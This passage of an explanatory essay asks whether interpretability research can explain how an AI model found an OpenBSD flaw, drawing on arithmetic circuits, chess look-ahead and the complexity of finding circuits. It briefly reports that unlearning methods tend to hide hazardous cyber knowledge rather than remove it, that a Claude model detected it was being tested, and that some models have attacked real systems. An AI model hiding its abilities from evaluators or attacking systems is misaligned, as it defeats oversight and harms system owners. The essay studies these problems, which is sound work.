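| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

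Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number rises to 286,000. Describing each of those neurons in 15 words would take more than four million words for a single token. That account would still leave out the connections between the neurons, which form about 41 billion pairs.

Goodfire's own figures look more favourable partly because of the model it chose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept all the neurons in an additional expert that handles every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together,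 12% are enough.

These counts are still a poor estimate of how long an explanation of one finding would be. They include everything the model needs to predict the next token, such as grammar, indentation and variable names, while a circuit for one decision includes only the parts that affect that decision. According to the post, the research organisation Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. However, predictions of a few difficult tokens could get much worse while the average loss stays within its limit. A weak activation that hardly matters for most text could lead a model to flag one line in the OpenBSD kernel as suspicious.

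Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is about whether parts have recognisable jobs rather than how much of the network's workings researchers understand. Nanda makes a related point with a deliberately silly example, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world, and neither label would reveal it.

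### Backups that hide a part's role

Switching off one part of a network can mislead researchers if other parts take over, an effect called self-repair. The classic example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary".

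Three heads did most of the copying of the right name to the output. When the researchers switched off all three, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, had started to copy the name instead.

Someone who looked only at the 5% would conclude that the three heads were unimportant. Suppose a part adds 3 points to the score for the right answer, and backups add 2.6 once it is removed. The score falls by only 0.4. The same could happen in a test of the OpenBSD finding. If researchers switched off the features for a missing check and the model still flagged the code, it might still have used those features before they were switched off. Backups might also explain why Gemma still identified about half of the vulnerable functions after Al Atiiq and colleagues removed 20 neurons.

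Researchers can prevent backups from compensating for a removed part by holding the later parts of the network at the activations recorded before the removal. They can then measure what the removed part contributed directly. They can also remove a part together with its suspected backups, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 groups of three, and current models have many more heads.

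Facts are similarly spread out. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a long explanation may still be understandable.

The opposite mistake is to think an ability is gone when it is only hidden. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So a low test score wouldn't show that a developer had removed a model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

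### Who thinks it can be done

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio comes closest to calling the goal impossible. In an October 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*, he doubted "for fundamental reasons" that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks. He hoped instead for AI systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret.

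*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) rejects the attempt to work out a network's mechanisms. It says that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves, and blames a flawed assumption underlying the work. This overstates the failure. Two months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and obtained the answer "Sacramento", which gave insight into one behaviour. The criticism is stronger against the hope that such successes would add up to an understanding of whole models, and Google DeepMind had just given its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

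Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more optimistic. In an April 2025 essay cited by Hendrycks and Hiscott, he called for more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Even such a tool might not show how a network found a particular vulnerability, since a medical scan can reveal a problem without following the activity of every cell.

Nanda's team takes a position in between. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested, in which adding a pattern to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

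Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, writes that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. That would be very useful for monitoring, where a warning sign may appear many times, but less useful for explaining a finding that depended on three particular concepts. If we take the figures to mean an independent 81% chance of detecting each concept, researchers would detect all three only 53% of the time.

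In September 2026, the security researcher Thomas Dullien compared reasoning models to fire, which people used long before they understood it. The comparison fits vulnerability reports that include a working demonstration better than it fits reports that no vulnerability was found.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its ambitious main goal of fully understanding the mechanisms in neural networks. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has concentrated more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and some have attacked real systems, so the company needs to find out why.

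Like the OpenBSD question, these investigations are about what the model was "thinking" when it took a particular action. Lindsey calls this a natural question for interpretability. Anthropic has therefore put less emphasis on explaining everything a model does and more on explaining particular things it did.

### Impossible or too expensive

The three premises show that to trace a finding, researchers must find the directions, label the neurons, and test parts together with their backups. They don't show that tracing is impossible, in the sense that no amount of money, computing power or skill could achieve it. Researchers with a model's weights can record every activation, repeat a forward pass and change any part they like, so they aren't missing any information about the computation.

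Some of that work is out of reach today. Anthropic researchers who mapped features in one of the company's commercial models in 2024 thought that finding all of them might take more computing power than training the model had, according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). But explaining how a model recognised one flaw doesn't require finding every feature, or making a graph for every token of a long run.

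The work that tracing takes can also change quickly. Much of what made GPT-2 XL's neurons reasonably seem unreadable in principle in 2023, given the 1.7% figure, was a limitation of the tools, even if Nanda is right that the newer standard is too loose. Larger models take more work to trace, but in all four of inneratom-ai's model families, the number of neurons needed per token grew more slowly than the model did.

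Better tools and more computing power could overcome all of these obstacles. But they would not help if the shortest description of how the network found the vulnerability were about as long as the computation itself.

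## Is there a compact explanation to be found at all?

Two studies of arithmetic had opposite results. In one, a small network added numbers by a method that fits into a few lines of trigonometry. In the other, much larger language models did arithmetic with thousands of small, overlapping rules that no short formula replaces. Researchers could read the individual parts in both cases. A short explanation exists if models spot flaws in code the way the small network adds, but the true explanation may be a long list of rules if they do it the way the larger models do arithmetic.

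### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had probably memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the other pairs right too.

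By then, the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. For each number a, it computed the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It then combined the two numbers with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the network computed cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

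One frequency isn't enough to pick out the right answer clearly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. The network therefore used five frequencies.

| Frequency k | Remaining angle when the answer is off by 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3° | 0.998 |
| 35 | 172° | −0.990 |
| 41 | 35° | 0.819 |
| 42 | 10° | 0.986 |
| 52 | 115° | −0.418 |
| Total | | 1.395 |

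The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, for a total of 5, and the wrong answer's total is no longer close to that. The table counts all five frequencies equally, but the network gives them somewhat different weights.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the scores with that sum, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it, so the explanation left out mostly noise.

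The network has about 226,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, but a reader needs only the formula, five frequencies and their strengths to predict its answers. However, modular addition itself has a short description. The researchers could also check every possible input, which nobody could do for a network that reads C functions.

### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the method that ordinary language models use for arithmetic. They studied four models with about 6 to 70 billion weights and gave them prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used only prompts that the model completed correctly. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find a circuit and another 100 to test it.

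To find the important parts, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of 158 and 38 changed. A few attention heads turned out to carry the numbers and the operation to the last token, where neurons in the later layers produced the answer. The researchers then set everything outside this circuit to its average activation and calculated

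faithfulness = (S_C − S₀) / (S_M − S₀)

where S is the score of the correct answer relative to the highest-scoring one, for the circuit alone (S_C), the whole model (S_M) and a model with every part set to its average (S₀). For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the average was 0.96, so the circuit accounted for nearly all of the model's performance.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many had an obvious pattern. One, for example, was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to the size of one of the two numbers and supplied information that later neurons could use.

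Rules like these can produce an exact answer even though none of them performs subtraction. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 180, another supports every answer that ends in 8, and a third supports every answer from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 could be the same kind of rule.

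Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. They counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the rule covers, so the 91% depends partly on that threshold. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the others, so the model doesn't have one central arithmetic unit. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and found that the model already relied mainly on it early in training. The network in Nanda's study, by contrast, first memorised and only later switched to a general method.

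At ten words per neuron, a description of how Llama 3 subtracts numbers up to 1,000 would run to 32,000 words. An explanation of a single subtraction could be much shorter, since only some of the rules apply to it. But we couldn't use a summary such as "several rules about ranges and final digits together produced 158" to predict whether the model will also get 227 − 69 right. We would need the full list of rules for that.

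### What this would mean for flaws in code

If a model had a general procedure for range checks, comparable to adding angles, it might represent both ends of a range, compare them with the checks in the code and flag any end the code doesn't check. Researchers could then explain the OpenBSD finding in a few sentences. They could also predict that the model would find the same flaw in another programming language, with other variable names, or with byte numbers that wrap around at 65,536 instead of four billion. Disabling the comparison should make the model miss the flaw in all of these versions.

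If Mythos Preview relies on a bag of rules, one neuron might respond to numbers received from the network, another to comparisons that use subtraction, and hundreds more to other details that often accompany flaws. The model would have flagged the OpenBSD code because enough of these rules happened to match. It would find the flaw in some equivalent versions of the code and miss it in others, and disabling any one rule would affect its results on only some versions.

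Researchers could test these predictions by editing the code, without finding a circuit. Fort's results with the FreeBSD function fit rules of thumb better than a general procedure, because most of the models still flagged the code after it was repaired. But those were smaller models, and a capable model could have both a general procedure and many rules of thumb.

Written reasoning complicates the comparison, because the arithmetic studies looked at answers that a network produces without writing out any steps. A model that writes out a subtraction column by column follows a procedure with a short description, even if it uses a bag of rules for each column. Similarly, three written conclusions could give a compact account of the OpenBSD run, even if the network reached each one through hundreds of rules.

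### Why did the engine find that move?

The closest precedent for explaining how a network made a particular discovery comes from chess. In a good puzzle, one move wins, but the reason only becomes clear several moves later. The neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, can often pick that move in a single forward pass, without trying out any continuations. It may have recognised a familiar pattern or worked out what happens next.

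*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from another position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a later move of the solution would land on that square. Ablating attention heads and training a probe gave further evidence that the network represented and used those later moves.

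For a single puzzle, this supports an explanation such as "the network chose the knight move partly because it represented the rook move that follows". This explanation is causal, short, and understandable to a chess player. But Jenner and colleagues say they don't understand the exact algorithm well, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. They showed that a later move mattered, but not how the network arrived at that move among all the legal ones. A trace of the OpenBSD finding could easily end at the same point, with good evidence that the wraparound mattered but no explanation of how the model arrived at it.

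In a later paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances. It also seems to consider several lines of play. How it looks ahead varies a lot with the position, so an explanation that holds for one puzzle may not hold for another.

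A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds a correct solution but drops it before the output, and concludes that learned priors, or general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead. Something similar could explain some of o3's failures in Heelan's test, if a general expectation that kernel code is safe outweighed a correct suspicion of a vulnerability.

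In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters studied positions that illustrated each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge beyond what people know about chess, but that people can learn it.

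This is encouraging because it shows that people can understand an unfamiliar concept. But the sample is small, and a player can learn a concept from examples without knowing how the network computes it. The study also explains general knowledge rather than why AlphaZero found a particular move.

Security researchers could run a similar experiment. They could look for a pattern of activations that is strong on the flawed OpenBSD function and weak on the repaired one, collect other code where the pattern is strong, and show that code to experienced reviewers. If the reviewers then found more flaws of this kind in new code than colleagues who had studied other flawed code, the pattern would correspond to an idea people can use. If they didn't, the pattern might be a mixture of rules with no common idea behind it, or the examples might have been badly chosen.

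### Two circuits, both correct

Even when a short explanation exists, it may not be the only one. Researchers usually either look for a circuit and then work out what it does, or propose an algorithm and then look for where the network carries it out. Both approaches can produce more than one answer, even for a network with four neurons.

Suppose the network should flag code that checks only one end of a range. It receives s, which is 1 if the code checks the start and 0 if it doesn't, and e, which does the same for the end. Its neurons compute the following, with any negative result set to zero:

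A = s − e, B = e − s, C = s + e, D = s + e − 1

The network flags the code if A + B + C − 2D is greater than 0.5.

| Start checked | End checked | A | B | C | D | Whole network | Only A + B | Only C − 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

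The whole network flags the right cases, and so do neurons A and B alone, or C and D alone. Neither pair works if it loses a neuron. A researcher who found A and B would report that the network looks for each kind of one-sided check separately. Another who found C and D would report that it counts the checks and cancels the alarm when there are two. Of the 16 possible sets of neurons, six, including the full set, reproduce the network's decision in every case.

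A and B would fail the completeness test described earlier, because the network still gets all four cases right without them. The complete explanation is that the network does the job in two ways at once.

That test doesn't settle what C and D mean, though. They could represent a logical rule, "at least one check but not both", or binary addition, in which C is the sum, D is the carry, and C − 2D is the last digit. Both descriptions fit the same neurons and all four inputs. They would lead to different predictions for code with three checks: addition would give 1 because three is odd, while the logical rule would give 0 because all the checks are present. This network can't receive such an input, but in a real model researchers could add a third check and see which prediction was right, provided they had thought of both descriptions.

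### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

A researcher can try every set of neurons in a network of four, but a network of 1,000 has about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 neurons, so any practical method has to avoid trying them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) study when an exhaustive search can be avoided. One of their problems is to find the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input, which is close to what someone tracing the OpenBSD finding would want.

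Many of these problems are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size). Several remain intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and when an approximate answer is enough. The proofs depend on two unproven assumptions.

One is that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no polynomial-time algorithm. The other is that FPT ≠ W[1], which concerns problems where one number is small, such as k when looking for k people in a group of n who all know each other. For some such problems, the work grows roughly as 2ᵏ × n, which is about a billion steps when k = 20 and n = 1,000. Trying every set of people takes closer to nᵏ steps, or 10⁶⁰. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm for finding k mutual acquaintances can keep the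 power of n fixed as k grows.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once, and it said that the time needed grows exponentially with n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

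2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, so ETH is false. But it is still far from polynomial, so the refutation does not refute P ≠ NP. If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the unknown constant factor, the exponent for a million variables falls only from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds once based on ETH still hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

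ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], but the reverse implication is not known. The refutation of ETH therefore removes one reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] without showing that it is false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses FPT ≠ W[1] as a replacement for ETH and recovers a number of older results from it. The refutation also disproved a closely related separation, FPT ≠ M[1], which researchers had shown to be equivalent to a version of ETH. M[1] is a class of problems contained in W[1].

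So the results by Adolfi and colleagues still rest on unproven assumptions. The proof in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, didn't settle P versus NP either, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out. A proof that P = NP would shock many computer scientists, but it could be good news for interpretability.

The refutation of ETH also illustrates the difference between a result and an account of how someone found it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told the news agency AFP that people who solve a problem also share their thought process, "which is often more valuable than the solution itself" (The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)). He would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking. Anyone can read the new algorithms or the OpenBSD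 patch, but neither explains what led a model to the discovery.

### From the worst case to a real network

The hardness results show that no efficient method works on every network, but one may still work on the networks that training produces. Proofs of this kind usually build a network whose weights encode a hard puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect Mythos Preview to resemble such a network. Programs for solving 3-SAT and similar problems can handle many large industrial cases, even though they can't solve the worst cases in a practical amount of time. The results by Adolfi and colleagues also cover only multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, so the proofs don't directly describe a language model, although attention heads would hardly make the general problem easier.

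However, nobody has proved that trained networks are atypical, easy cases. The successful examples in the literature may not be representative, because they are partly the ones that researchers were able to solve.

The difficulty disappears if the goal is smaller. Adolfi and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one part it needs to do so. For a network with 1,000 neurons, a researcher could put the neurons in any order and switch off the first 500, then switch off more if the output stays the same or fewer if it changes. After about ten such steps, the search finds a single neuron whose removal from the remaining circuit changes the output.

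The resulting circuit may include hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful, and removing neurons in a different order might give a different circuit. But showing that a particular neuron was indispensable, given the others that remained, would be a real result for someone studying the OpenBSD finding. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims at automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

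Checking a proposed circuit on one input is also much easier than finding the smallest circuit. A researcher can run the flawed function through the circuit and see whether the suspicion still appears. Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit through simple experiments on one part at a time, which didn't guarantee that it was the smallest, and it still reached a faithfulness of 0.96.

### Computations with no shorter description

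A different argument, based on counting, is that some computations have no compact explanation, however good the search. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ descriptions more than k bits shorter. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description that much shorter than itself. For k = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

The same holds for rules. Suppose a network classifies code as suspicious or not from 20 yes-or-no facts about it. There are 1,048,576 combinations of facts, so a complete table of its outputs needs one bit for each. For more than 99.9% of all possible tables, no description is more than ten bits shorter than the table. If the network's outputs formed such a table, any accurate explanation of its behaviour would be about as long as the table.

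But if a network finds new flaws, its verdicts can't be unrelated to one another. Its training covers only a tiny fraction of possible programs, so if the right answer for each new program were unrelated to the others, the network could only guess. Its success on code that nobody had flagged shows that its behaviour has regularities, and regularities allow a shorter description. The counting argument applies to nearly all possible functions, but it needn't apply to this one, because training doesn't pick a function at random.

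This rules out the extreme case, but a description can be much shorter than the network and still be far too long, which would be almost as inconvenient. Security involves many separate facts, such as which C functions don't limit what they read, how particular protocols number their data, and what programmers tend to forget. If researchers compressed a 60-gigabyte model a thousandfold without losing anything important, they would still have 60 megabytes, or roughly ten million words.

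Most of those ten million words would be irrelevant to any one finding. The length of the rest depends on how many separate influences contributed to that finding. A paragraph could cover three strong influences, but a list of three thousand weak ones would have no obvious place to stop.

The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader knows. A programmer needs only the three words "signed integer overflow", but explaining the idea with a clock face took several paragraphs. If AlphaZero's concepts go beyond existing chess knowledge, a grandmaster who has learned one could follow a short explanation where previously it would have been long or impossible. So a computation that seems impossible to describe briefly in today's vocabulary may have a short description once someone has invented and taught the right word.

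Someone could prove that a compact explanation of the OpenBSD finding exists by producing one, but anyone is unlikely to prove that none exists. No program can find the shortest description of every object, and for any given system of mathematical axioms, there is some length such that nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular object needs a longer description. People who doubt that there is a compact explanation can only point to failed attempts to find one.

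### Explanations with exceptions

Most useful explanations leave something out. Suppose "the model flags code that checks one end of a range but not the other" correctly predicted what Mythos Preview does with 93 of 100 edited versions of the OpenBSD function. The seven wrong predictions might come from dozens of small rules that nobody has listed. The sentence would still be a good explanation for most purposes, and much better than a complete list too long to read.

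A compact explanation might also fail on the case that matters. Nikankin and colleagues report an average faithfulness of 96%, but their circuit could still handle some individual sums badly. Similarly, an explanation that holds for 93 versions of the function could be wrong about the original, so researchers would have to test it on the original too.

Networks trained in different ways can learn different circuits for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these apparently different solutions are all instances of a single abstract algorithm. If that is right, a description of the shared algorithm and a description of one network's neurons can both be correct, at different levels of detail.

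The OpenBSD finding could be explained at three levels: the model's written conclusions, its features for missing checks and wraparound, and thousands of individual neurons. These explanations would be compatible if a change at one level had the effects that the others predict. For example, suppressing the wraparound features should weaken the neurons that favour words about overflow, and the model should then stop writing about wraparound. If it didn't stop, the explanation based on those features would be wrong or incomplete, even if it summarised the neurons neatly.

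A programmer who wants to know why the model reported this function could accept the one-sentence explanation that is right 93 times out of 100, once it has passed the test on the original code. To remove the ability from the model, a developer would also have to explain the seven exceptions.
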